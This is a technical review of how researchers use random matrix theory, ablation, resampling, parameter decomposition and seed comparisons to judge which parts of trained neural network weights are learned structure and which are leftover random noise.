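Each singular vector of a purely random matrix points in a random direction. If the vector has m entries and length 1, its entries should look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas distribution. For a vector of 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is 1/64.

The usual check is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, found that the standard test needs a correction because fixing a vector's length makes its entries slightly dependent. They simulated 50,000 random vectors of length 1 to get correct p-values, then averaged the p-values over 15 neighboring singular vectors.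 In a random matrix, these averages stay near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

In the first hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the test averages fell clearly below the random range for singular values above 2.3. This threshold is close to the upper edge of about 2 from a Marchenko-Pastur fit. The two methods use different information, so their agreement is better evidence for a boundary than either result alone. By the vector test, 14.3 percent of the singular vectors deviated and the rest looked random.

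Many of the bulk singular vectors looked too random, with average p-values above 0.5. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so if a few leading vectors have a nonzero average entry, the others must have average entries unusually close to zero. Staats and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding a rank-ten pattern to a random matrix, which raised the average p-value to 0.71.

The test depends only on the distribution of the entries, not their order, so a pass is less informative than a failure. For example, an input direction that picks out a sharp edge in an image would pass if its entries happened to follow a bell curve, and shuffling the pixels would not change its p-value.

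### How much of an image classifier looks random

Thamm and colleagues ran the full set of tests on small CIFAR-10 classifiers and on AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 trained on ImageNet. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, training barely changed the bulk of the second layer's singular values but added a tail of larger ones. The gaps between singular values were consistent with a random matrix in all 22 layers they checked. In most layers, the singular vectors looked random except for those with the largest singular values. One convolutional layer also had deviating vectors with small singular values, but it had only 300 singular values, too few for a reliable result.

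They conclude that most of the weight content carries no relevant information. This is plausible for their own small networks, but the training recipe favored it. They used a low learning rate and, in the fully connected networks, no weight decay, so nothing erased the starting values. These networks also fit the training images perfectly but classified only about 55 percent of the test images correctly.

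To show where memorized facts end up, Staats and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 0, 40 or 100 percent of the labels shuffled. A shuffled label follows no rule, so a network can only memorize it. Their fully connected network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training labels at every level of shuffling. Its test accuracy was 57 percent with correct labels, 41 percent with 40 percent shuffled, and 10 percent, or chance level, with all labels shuffled.

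Setting singular values to zero, from the smallest upward, while measuring training accuracy shows where a network stores memorized labels. In one convolutional layer, a network trained on correct labels could lose about 90 percent of its singular values before accuracy dropped sharply, compared with only about 30 percent for a network trained on random labels. The general rule was in the largest singular values, and the memorized labels were mostly in the intermediate ones.

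The singular vectors in that intermediate range nevertheless passed the Porter-Thomas test, and shuffling 40 percent of the labels hardly changed the p-values. The network needs this part of its weights to reproduce its training labels, but the vector test can't distinguish it from noise. The boundary also depends on how long training lasts. When Staats and colleagues kept training long after the network reached perfect training accuracy, the rule and the memorized labels seemed to mix across the spectrum.

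### What pruning adds

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, used the fitted bulk to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. Their main example is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Two of its matrices had very different spectra, a difference that a single noise percentage for the whole network would hide. In one, 99.73 percent of the spectrum lay in the bulk, with a fit error of 0.01. If such a matrix had 768 singular values, about two would be outliers. In the other, the bulk fraction was 73 percent, but the fit error was 0.74, so the Marchenko-Pastur law described the matrix badly and the 73 percent means little.

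Without pruning, the network classified 85.11 percent of ImageNet test images correctly. After pruning and a short round of further training, the results were:

| Method | Half of the weights removed | 70 percent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Remove the part below the fitted edge | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Use the fit as a guide and restore useful weights | 83.37% | 78.01% |

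The spectral information clearly helped, especially at 70 percent. But the direct method, which treats everything below the edge as removable, did worse than the method that put some weights back. Berlyand and colleagues acknowledge that not every direction below the edge is noise. The additional training also complicates the result, because it can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for useful ones that pruning removed. The experiment shows that the network can work without half of its weights, but it doesn't show that those weights were noise.

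### Language models

Language models depart further from the simple picture. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B and BERT, an older language model from Google. In these models, attention moves information between tokens using query, key, value and output matrices. The query matrices had many large outliers in all three models, while the attention-output matrices stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

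To check that the outliers were learned, the researchers compared each matrix's singular vectors with the directions in which the layer's inputs varied most. In one BERT matrix with 768-dimensional inputs, the cosine between a singular vector and its best-matching input direction exceeded 0.5 for singular values outside the bulk and was much lower for those inside it. A random vector's best match would have a cosine of roughly 0.12. This check requires data as well as weights, but it gives much stronger evidence than the spectrum alone because it links the outliers to the layer's inputs.

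Some of the matching vectors had unusually small singular values, below the lower edge of the law. For a square random matrix that edge is zero, so no singular value can fall below it, but these small outliers appeared in several rectangular matrices, including Llama's key and value matrices. Marking only the large outliers misses them, and deleting small singular values can damage these models.

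A random-looking spectrum isn't evidence of leftover initialization. The spectrum of Pythia's final attention-output matrix looks random, but after the first 1,000 updates the matrix had learned directions that matched its inputs. That match faded later in training, and the matrix also shrank. Because regularization had changed the scale of some matrices, the law for random spectra had to be fitted using each matrix's own variance.

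Other language model weights fit the law only in a more flexible form. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analyzed the token table of GPT-2, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. Apart from about 10 to 30 outliers, the spectrum closely matched a generalized Marchenko-Pastur law, which allows noise to be stronger in some directions than in others. If training caused those differences, the fitted noise would include them.

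### When the bulk has no clear edge

The threshold of 1 in the 4096-by-4096 example assumes that the number of learned patterns is negligible compared with the size of the matrix. Forner and colleagues worked out what happens when the learned part takes up a fixed fraction of the available directions. The patterns then widen and reshape the bulk, and their singular values merge into a continuous band of their own. That band separates from the noise only if the patterns are stronger than the usual threshold. For a square matrix with τ = 1 and patterns of equal size θ, the new threshold is approximately

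θ² = 1 + 2.4 × f^(1/3)

where f is the learned fraction of the directions. The cube root makes even a small fraction costly. With 4 learned patterns in the 4096-by-4096 matrix, each must have a size of about 1.11 to separate. With 41 patterns, or 1 percent of the directions, the figure is about 1.23. The approximation holds only for small fractions. In the CIFAR-10 layer that Nishikawa and colleagues studied, 22 to 25 percent of the singular values were outliers, so formulas for a few isolated patterns no longer strictly apply to it.

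Martin and Hinrichs make the more basic objection that the best-trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra, rather than a random bulk plus a few outliers. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, large values become rarer so slowly that no natural cutoff exists. The density in the tail is proportional to λ^(−α), where λ is a squared singular value up to a fixed scale. Martin and Hinrichs report an α between 2 and 6 for 80 to 90 percent of layers in large, well-trained models, and they associate an α of 2 with ideal learning. They attribute the tail to correlations that the weights acquired in training, because the individual weights aren't heavy-tailed. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) also reports that a heavy-tailed version of the Marchenko-Pastur law often fits trained weights well.

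If the tail has no edge, the estimated share of noise depends on the analyst's choice of cutoff. At α = 2, raising the cutoff for singular values by 41 percent halves the number of outliers, and the spectrum gives no reason to prefer either cutoff.

Thamm and colleagues tested eight layers and rejected a power law in six, though they don't dispute that the tail is long. Martin and Hinrichs say that another group probably failed to find power laws because it didn't estimate the exponent and the starting point of the tail together. That explanation doesn't apply to Thamm and colleagues, who fitted both with the same software package that Martin and Hinrichs use.

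Both groups analyzed the third fully connected layer of VGG19. Martin and Hinrichs present it as a typical good power-law fit. Thamm and colleagues found an exponent α of 2.07 and couldn't reject the power law when they tested it alone (p = 0.059), but a version that falls off faster at the largest values fit significantly better. Martin and Hinrichs accept such truncated versions and explain the faster decline by the finite size of the matrix. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether α is a real property of the layer or, as Thamm and colleagues hold, only a convenient summary.

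A weight matrix with a heavy-tailed spectrum can still contain ordinary noise. Forner and colleagues added independent noise to a full-rank learned part whose squared singular values followed a power law, and the upper part of the combined spectrum still followed it. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) points out that trained weights are strongly correlated and not truly random, and treats random matrix theory as a useful description of them. On that view, fitting a heavy-tailed random matrix law to a layer doesn't show that any part of the layer is noise.

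### Learned weights that pass every test

Thamm and colleagues also trained a 512-unit network in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change during training. Its second layer passed every test for randomness, with singular values that followed the Marchenko-Pastur law almost exactly and singular-vector p-values that stayed near 0.5 across the whole spectrum. The network still classified 50.4 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 55.2 percent for a network trained in the usual way.

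When Thamm and colleagues reset the layer to its starting weights and left the other layers as they were, accuracy fell from 50.4 to 42.3 percent, so the layer had learned something. The tests missed this because training had changed the weights so little compared with their random starting values. After subtracting the starting weights, they found a random-looking bulk plus a few large singular values with non-random vectors, much like an ordinary trained layer. An analyst with only the final weights would have had no reason to suspect any learning in that layer.

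Having a saved copy of the initial weights would not help with another of Thamm and colleagues' examples. In it, a teacher network has purely random weights, and a student network of the same design learns to imitate it perfectly by arriving at the same weights. Those weights contain everything the student needs for the task, but no test in this section would find a departure from randomness. Whether the method works therefore depends on the task. Thamm and colleagues argue that it works for image classification because the rule behind the labels fits into a low-rank part of the weights, and they leave open how far this holds for other problems.

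## Testing whether the apparent noise affects what the network does

A layer can pass every randomness test and still be essential to the network, so a more direct approach is to change the suspected noise, run the network again and measure how much worse it gets. Researchers use four kinds of change:

| Change | If performance survives | If performance collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Reset: return a layer to its saved starting values | The network doesn't need what the layer learned | What the layer learned matters |
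| Resample: replace the suspected noise with fresh noise of the same statistics | Only the statistics of the noise matter | The network relies on these particular values |
| Delete: set the suspected noise to zero | The network doesn't need the noise | The network needs the values, or at least the signal strength they provide |
| Keep only the signs: give every weight in a layer the same size | The exact sizes don't matter | Some differences in size matter |

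The analyst shouldn't train the network again after the change because, as with pruning, training could repair the damage.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of damage. A classifier can get 90 of 100 images right both before and after a change but make its ten errors on entirely different images, so that 20 of its answers have changed. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) therefore compares a network's output probabilities, rather than its accuracy, before and after resampling a layer.

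### Resetting and resampling whole layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved the starting weights of their image classifiers so they could try the first two changes on the same layers. One network had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits. Resampling any single layer reduced its accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its starting values also greatly reduced accuracy, but resetting any other single layer caused almost no loss.

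Both tests fill a layer with random values from the same distribution, and neither set contains information about digits. But the rest of the network trained alongside only the values that the reset restores. Together, the tests show that the network doesn't need what an upper layer learned but does need the particular random values the layer started with. An analyst who ran only the resampling test would wrongly conclude that every layer had learned something essential.

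The distance a layer had moved during training didn't predict whether resetting it would hurt the network's performance. Zhang and colleagues measured that distance by the root-mean-square change and by the largest change in any single weight, but they didn't try the spectral norm, which might have been more informative. Width mattered more, since resetting the upper layers did less harm in wider networks. This effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task than classifying digits.

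A network that tolerates resetting any one of several layers may not tolerate resetting them all together. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers, resetting every layer above the first at once seriously harmed performance, while resetting alternate layers did little harm. Adding up the results of single-layer tests therefore overstates how much of a network is dispensable.

In residual networks, by contrast, the blocks that survived a reset also survived resampling. Each block of layers adds its output to its input, and these blocks probably survived because their output was small compared with the input that bypassed them. The final classification layer, which has no bypass, survived only the reset.

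*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) ran both tests on speech recognition models. Resets did slightly less damage than resampling, but the pattern across layers was similar, and larger models had more layers that tolerated both. The paper suggests that when training is spread over many devices, a server could send a random seed instead of the weights for the most tolerant layers. If any draw from the right distribution works, the particular values are noise as far as the network's behavior is concerned.

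Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments without weight decay, although the differences between layers were still clear when they added it. A reset is harder to interpret in a language model whose starting values have decayed to almost nothing, because it inserts values that the final network no longer contains. This makes it much like resampling.

### How trained weights come to depend on random ones

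A network can come to depend on random weights that training never changed. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and should output x. Its hidden layer has two units and no ReLU, and the weights of those units stay fixed at their random initial values, (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the units compute 2x + y and x + y. Training adjusts only the two output weights and settles on 1 and −1, which gives (2x + y) − (x + y) = x.

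If we resample the hidden layer, the new draw might contain the same four numbers in a different order, (1, 2) and (1, 1). The hidden units would then compute x + 2y and x + y, and the network would output y. The output weights still contain everything the network learned, but they are correct only for the original hidden weights.

Fixed random layers can also be useful in real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks with most blocks frozen at their starting values, and others with the same blocks removed. On ImageNet, the 152-layer network had an error rate of 31.7 percent when fully trained, 35.8 percent with the blocks frozen and 41.5 percent with them removed. But the 50-layer network had a higher error rate with the blocks frozen (44.4 percent) than with them removed (41.5 percent). On CIFAR-10, freezing and removing the blocks of the 152-layer network gave almost the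 same result.

Staats and colleagues tested how much trained layers depend on random ones by deleting parts of the random layers. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with four hidden layers. One was trained in full and reached 53.5 percent accuracy, while the other had its first two layers frozen at random values and reached 46 percent. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80 percent of their total was gone. The fully trained network was still 50 percent accurate, but the accuracy of the one with random layers fell to chance.

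The likely reason is that a random matrix has no preferred directions, so the later layers learn to use all of them. Deleting the smallest singular values of a random 512-by-512 matrix until 80 percent of their sum is gone leaves only about a tenth of its directions. In a trained layer, the information that later layers use is concentrated in a few large singular values, which survive the deletion. The tests in the previous section would therefore have wrongly labeled the random layers, rather than the trained ones, as disposable.

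### Transformers with random interiors

The most extreme version of this experiment trains only the two ends of a language model. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, fixed all the layers between the input and output tables at their random starting values. Training could change only how the model encoded tokens and positions on the way in, and how it converted the last layer's result into scores on the way out. They compared these models with fully trained ones on four tasks. Each figure is the median test accuracy over ten random starts of a two-layer model:

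| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recalling the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Training both ends was important. When only the output table could change, the model got 0.4 percent of new modular additions right, although it fitted 48 percent of the training examples.

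Zhong and Andreas attribute the wide models' success to "subspace selection". A wide random network responds differently to inputs in different directions, and a few of these directions happen to support the required computation. Training the input table moves the tokens into those directions, and the trained output table reads off the result. To test the limits of this, they had models with random interiors imitate smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, so a random interior seems to support only fairly small computations.

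Tasks that need many unrelated facts confirm this limit. In one test, models had to memorize random pairings of two-number keys with single numbers. A fully trained model of width 128 learned 81 percent of the pairings and stored 2.9 bits per weight, while the version with a random interior learned 4.5 percent and stored 0.4 bits per trainable weight. On simple children's stories, a random-interior model of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical text, but its loss was 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32, compared with 1.35 for the best fully trained models.

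The tables contain everything a random-interior model learned, but they work only because of what the interior computes. Zhong and Andreas conclude more broadly that inspecting a model's weight matrices without studying its behavior on real data may never fully characterize what it learned.

The later paper *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights, including the tables, reproduce a kernel estimator. This standard method predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving nearby ones more weight. The theorem includes a constant that depends on the model's particular random weights. All the information about the task is in the prompt, but the computation still uses the untrained weights.

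### Deleting small singular values in language models

A natural way to test whether small singular values are noise is to delete them. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues did this with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size and split them into ten equal groups. Then they set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

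Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily from the largest tenth to the smallest. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, as expected from their random-looking spectra. But in the up- and down-projection matrices, which widen and narrow the signal inside each layer, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

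This is surprising at first, because deleting a small singular value changes the matrix less than deleting a larger one. The shape of these matrices probably explains it. They aren't square, so they can have outliers below the lower edge of the random range, and such an outlier is evidence that training reduced the network's response to one direction. A weak response can still matter if the layer's inputs are large in that direction, and setting it to zero discards the adjustment made in training.

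Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth Is in There* that reducing the rank of selected layers by deleting small singular values could improve language models' reasoning, but Hsu and colleagues (2022) had found those values essential when compressing language models. Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a specific task. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before deleting singular values, while Sharma and colleagues didn't fine-tune at all.

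To test this, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but deleting them after fine-tuning sharply reduced it. They conclude that fine-tuning stores information in the small singular values. They also warn that deletion could undo the training that makes a model safe, though they didn't test this on a safety-trained model.

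The experiment only partly supports their first conclusion. When deletion came first, fine-tuning could have repaired the damage, so the result doesn't show that the small values were useless beforehand. The Pythia results suggest that small values are useful, since deleting them hurt that model without any fine-tuning. The scale of the deletion may also explain some of the disagreement, because Sharma and colleagues changed selected layers while Staats and colleagues changed many matrices at once.

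Deleting inert noise would not change a model's performance. So if deleting some singular values improves the model, those values were affecting its behavior, and an explanation of the original model would have to account for them.

### Keeping only the signs

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, tested how much the sizes of weights matter. They trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 64 units, to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 7, an easy task, or 7 and 9, a harder one. When they reduced every weight to +1 or −1, the network trained on the easy task remained fairly accurate, but the accuracy of the one trained on the harder task fell to chance.

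A further test suggests that the hard classifier doesn't need precise weights, despite the collapse. When the researchers deleted the smallest weights before reducing the rest to their signs, accuracy on the hard task suddenly recovered. At some pruning levels, the sign-only network was more accurate than the ordinary network with the same weights deleted.

Keeping only the signs makes the tiniest weights as large as all the others. Suppose a unit has 100 weights of size 1 and 600 weights of size 0.01 with random signs. For inputs of size 1, the small weights typically contribute about 0.24 to the unit's output, but they contribute about 24 if all weights are set to size 1. The sign-only test therefore turns harmless weights into serious noise. It shows that the network needs some weights to stay near zero, but it doesn't show that the exact sizes of the others matter.

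Jankowski and colleagues also rearranged the weights in seven ways. Accuracy stayed high only when each connection kept its original sign and each unit kept its numbers of positive and negative connections. When a shuffle preserved those numbers but not the individual signs, accuracy fell to chance, so the arrangement of the signs matters as well as their counts.

In DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers tested on finding names in text, the deeper layers worked just as well with only the signs of their weights, while the earliest layers were the most fragile. Frankle and colleagues, whose experiments appear in the first section, found that signs alone weren't enough for image classifiers early in training.

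A network can pass the test without having learned its signs. *Sign Lock-In* reports that weights tend to keep their initial random signs, and the rest of the network can adapt to those signs as it does to any other fixed random values. Finding out which signs training changed requires comparing the trained weights with the starting weights.

### Directions that leave the loss unchanged

The interventions so far replace a large part of the weights at once. Another approach is to count the directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25).

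The initialization determines which solution training reaches, as in the a + b example from the first section. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. A network that starts at (1, 0) therefore ends near (1.27, 0.79), and one that starts at (2, 1) ends near (1.82, 0.55), but the two trained networks compute the same function.

From (1, 1), a small step along the curve raises the loss much less than a step of the same size across it. Moving to (1.1, 0.9) gives a loss of 0.0001, while moving to (1.1, 1.1) gives 0.0441. But the curve bends, so going ten times as far in the first direction leads to (2, 0), where the loss is 1. A network can therefore still work after small changes to its apparent noise but fail when an analyst deletes all of it.

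The local learning coefficient measures how many directions matter near a given set of weights. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Consider all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each direction in which the loss rises like a square contributes ½ to λ, so 2λ is an effective count of the directions that matter:

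| Loss near the minimum | Volume within ε | λ | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | proportional to ε | 1 | 2 |
| (ab − 1)² | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| a² + b⁴ | proportional to ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1.5 |

The last row shows why the count needn't be a whole number. The loss rises with b, but so slowly at first that b counts as half a direction. For real networks, researchers estimate λ by randomly moving the weights near their trained values and measuring the average increase in loss.

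The earlier network with the random hidden layer has six weights, but its output depends on only two numbers, the final multipliers of x and y. This leaves four free directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Resampling the hidden layer still broke the network, because the free directions involve the hidden and output weights together. With output weights of −1 and 2, the resampled hidden layer gives the correct output: −(x + 2y) + 2(x + y) = x. A collapse after resampling therefore shows only that an analyst can't replace the random values without also changing other weights.

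This freedom is useful for explanation, because an analyst could describe an equivalent network with simpler weights. A real network with ReLUs between the layers has much less of it. The only replacements that work in general for such networks are reordering the units and rescaling each one, with matching changes in the next layer, although a particular trained network may allow others.

### Where parameter decomposition puts the remainder

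The learning coefficient averages over all the data, but many weights matter for only some inputs. Parameter decomposition tries to separate these weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few parts for any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible.

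The first condition means that the decomposition must include every weight, including any values left over from initialization that the network never uses.

Parts can also add up to the original weights without revealing anything about the original network. Braun and colleagues give an example in which someone trains 1,000 specialist networks that have nothing to do with the original. Their weights won't sum to the original's, but adding one thousandth of the difference to each specialist fixes this and barely changes how any of them behaves. A single specialist can then handle each input. To exclude such cases, the method must also require that removing the unused parts in any combination, or shrinking them by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.

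Later versions build this rule into training. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits the weights into parts that each read one input direction and write to one output direction. A second network predicts how important each part is for a given input. The method multiplies each unimportant part by a random number between 0 and 1 and trains the parts so that the output stays the same. The first two methods worked on toy models whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew.

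In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever important. The model needed an average of 205 parts at each position in a text.

Their method gives each matrix an extra part, the remainder, which is the original matrix minus the sum of all the other parts. By definition, the remainder is never important. Training shrinks it and also checks that removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged. Removing the remainder raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The increase is small, but the original model had reached a loss of 2.72 after 82 percent of its training. Keeping only the parts that mattered for each input raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent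 of its training.

The remainder does not directly measure the noise in the network. The method penalizes a part for being important but not for being large, so parts that the model never needs can also absorb random weights. Some noise may also be mixed into the useful parts, and the remainder need not come from initialization.

The stricter rule was also hard to satisfy. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant parts. They measured the damage by the divergence between the original and changed output probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of these parts changes the output greatly.

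Part of this may be a flaw in the decomposition, but random noise alone could produce a similar result. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some internal value, with random signs. Their total is typically about 1 or −1, because most of the contributions cancel out. If an optimizer removes all the parts with negative contributions, the remaining 5,000 or so add about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the optimizer use the same removals for every text in a batch, since noise that adds up on one text will usually cancel on another. They say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how robust a good decomposition should be.

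The remainder also depends on which inputs the analyst wants to explain. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the parts that process chosen inputs and put everything else into one large catch-all part. They extracted the parts that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, from the same kind of four-layer model, using about 7 percent of the computation that the full decomposition had needed. The catch-all in this case contains most of what the model learned, so treating it as noise would be a mistake.

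A decomposition can avoid the remainder by not requiring its parts to add up to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one such method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which reconstructs gradients for individual inputs instead. The gradient is zero along any weight direction that never affects the output, so unused leftover initialization doesn't appear in the result. Random weights that the network does use still produce gradients, which the method would have to account for like any others.

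## Comparing training runs to find where the randomness came from

The tests so far use a single trained network. An analyst with enough compute to train the network again can change one source of randomness at a time and see which parts of the weights change with it.

### Changing one source at a time

The two main random inputs to training are the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each can have its own seed, so an analyst can change one while keeping the other fixed.

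Suppose the variation in the final weights has three parts: V_start from the starting values, V_order from the data order, and V_mix from the particular combination of the two. Two runs differ by twice the variance of whatever they don't share, so the average squared distances between runs are:

- same start, different order: 2(V_order + V_mix)
- different start, same order: 2(V_start + V_mix)
- both different: 2(V_start + V_order + V_mix)

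If these distances are 20, 90 and 100, V_start is 40 (half of 100 − 20), V_order is 5 (half of 100 − 90), and V_mix is 5. Repeating a run with both seeds unchanged shows how much variation comes from the hardware, since parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

The distances mean little until the analyst accounts for the order of the neurons. If a hidden layer has weight rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), swapping them leaves the network's output unchanged as long as the next layer's columns are swapped too, but the squared distance between the two versions of the layer is 2. Analysts usually correct for this by feeding both networks the same inputs, pairing the units whose outputs agree best, and reordering one network to match the other. Runs with a common start need less reordering because their units begin in the same positions, so skipping this step inflates V_start in particular.

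Comparing seeds also requires checking what each seed changed. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 new training runs of Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes, and finds highly consistent training across them. In these runs the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The suite also includes variants meant to differ only in their starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the released versions didn't actually use different initialization seeds, so comparing them would have shown no effect of initialization. Two replacements had to be trained for that study.

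### The rainbow model

Pairing units works only if two runs learn the same units, and in wide networks they often don't. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the runs instead share a distribution of weights. In this model, training shapes the distribution, and each unit's weights are drawn from it at random.

In the simplest version the distribution is Gaussian, so its covariance describes it completely. The covariance records how widely the units' weights spread in each direction. For a weight matrix W with n rows, one per unit, it is C = WᵀW/n, and the layer factors as

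W = G × C^(1/2)

where G is a matrix of independent random numbers and C^(1/2) stretches them. Suppose training triples the spread along the first of two directions. A unit that started at (0.5, −1.2) ends at (1.5, −1.2), and one that started at (−0.2, 0.7) ends at (−0.6, 0.7). Every run learns the tripling, but the 0.5 and the −0.2 are chance.

Deeper layers are harder to compare because two runs with different first-layer units represent the same information in different coordinates, so their second-layer covariances differ by a rotation. Guth and colleagues calculate the rotation that best maps one network's layer outputs onto the other's. They fit it on training images and measure the remaining mismatch on test images, so overfitting can't make the networks appear to agree.

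Most of the experiments use scattering networks, which are image classifiers that have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine channels. In a seven-hidden-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the mismatch shrank in every layer as width increased. It also shrank in most layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, but in its last few layers the mismatch was still about as large as the outputs at the greatest width tested.

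In smaller networks with three hidden layers, the strongest directions of the covariances agreed across runs after alignment. The rest of the spectrum followed the Marchenko-Pastur law, and averaging over more networks flattened it, as expected for independent noise. Only about 30 of 128 directions mattered for accuracy. Comparing runs supports the division into outliers and bulk better than any single spectrum could, because it shows that the outliers recur while the details of the bulk change.

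If the covariance contains what the network learned, fresh draws from it should work about as well as the trained weights. Guth, Ménard and Rochette, in *What has my network learned?*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw new first-layer weights with the learned covariance.
2. Run images through the new layer and find the rotation that aligns its outputs with the original's.
3. Rotate the second layer's covariance to match, draw new weights from it, and continue upward.

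At the largest width, the trained CIFAR-10 network was 92 percent accurate and the resampled one was 85 percent accurate. Retraining the resampled network's final layer raised its accuracy to 89 percent. Most methods that use unlearned features of this kind stay below 83 percent, though Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90 percent.

Resampling did far more damage in the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but they drew weights from the initial distribution and left the other layers unchanged. In this experiment, the weights are drawn from the learned distribution and every later layer is rotated to fit them.

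The Gaussian version fits worse in narrower networks, and it was inadequate for ImageNet at practical widths. Units in such networks sometimes specialize in recognizable features, and a single Gaussian could not generate the edge detectors of an ordinary image classifier. The result therefore applies to wide networks with some built-in structure, trained on a fairly easy task.

For the CIFAR-10 network, Guth and colleagues also traced the random draws to the initialization. Training mostly stretched the weights along a few directions and left the units' relative positions close to where they began. Undoing the stretch nearly recovers the starting weights, and batch noise was negligible. Subtracting the starting weights would give a confusing picture of this network, because the displacement still contains the initialization's randomness, scaled by a learned amount. For example, the unit that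 went from 0.5 to 1.5 has a displacement of 1.0, which is twice its random starting value.

### Identifying a model's seed after training

Some traces of the random initialization show up in a model's behavior. An untrained language model already favors certain tokens. According to Li and colleagues, this happens because nonlinear steps such as ReLU treat positive and negative values differently, which gives hidden values a nonzero average on any input. The next random matrix turns that average into a fixed direction. Attention then averages over many tokens, which cancels their differences and strengthens the shared direction. In a simplified model, the average cosine between outputs for unrelated inputs was 0.31 after one layer and 0.98 after averaging over 128 tokens.

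The seed determines which tokens an untrained model predicts most often. In an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for 6.35 percent of long random inputs. With another seed, a different token was the top prediction for 10.2 percent. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an even spread would give each about 0.002 percent.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these preferences to test whether two models share an origin. The test feeds the same random inputs to both and picks the outputs that both models score lowest on average. For each of these outputs, it checks whether the two models rank the inputs similarly, then compares the correlations with those of unrelated random matrices.

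In one experiment, four small models were trained from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of the same text in the same order. The test matched all four to their own starting weights at p < 0.01. It matched none of the four mismatched pairs (lowest p = 0.035), so shared data didn't produce false matches. The surviving correlation in token preferences was only about 0.006, which the test can detect mainly because it pools so many inputs.

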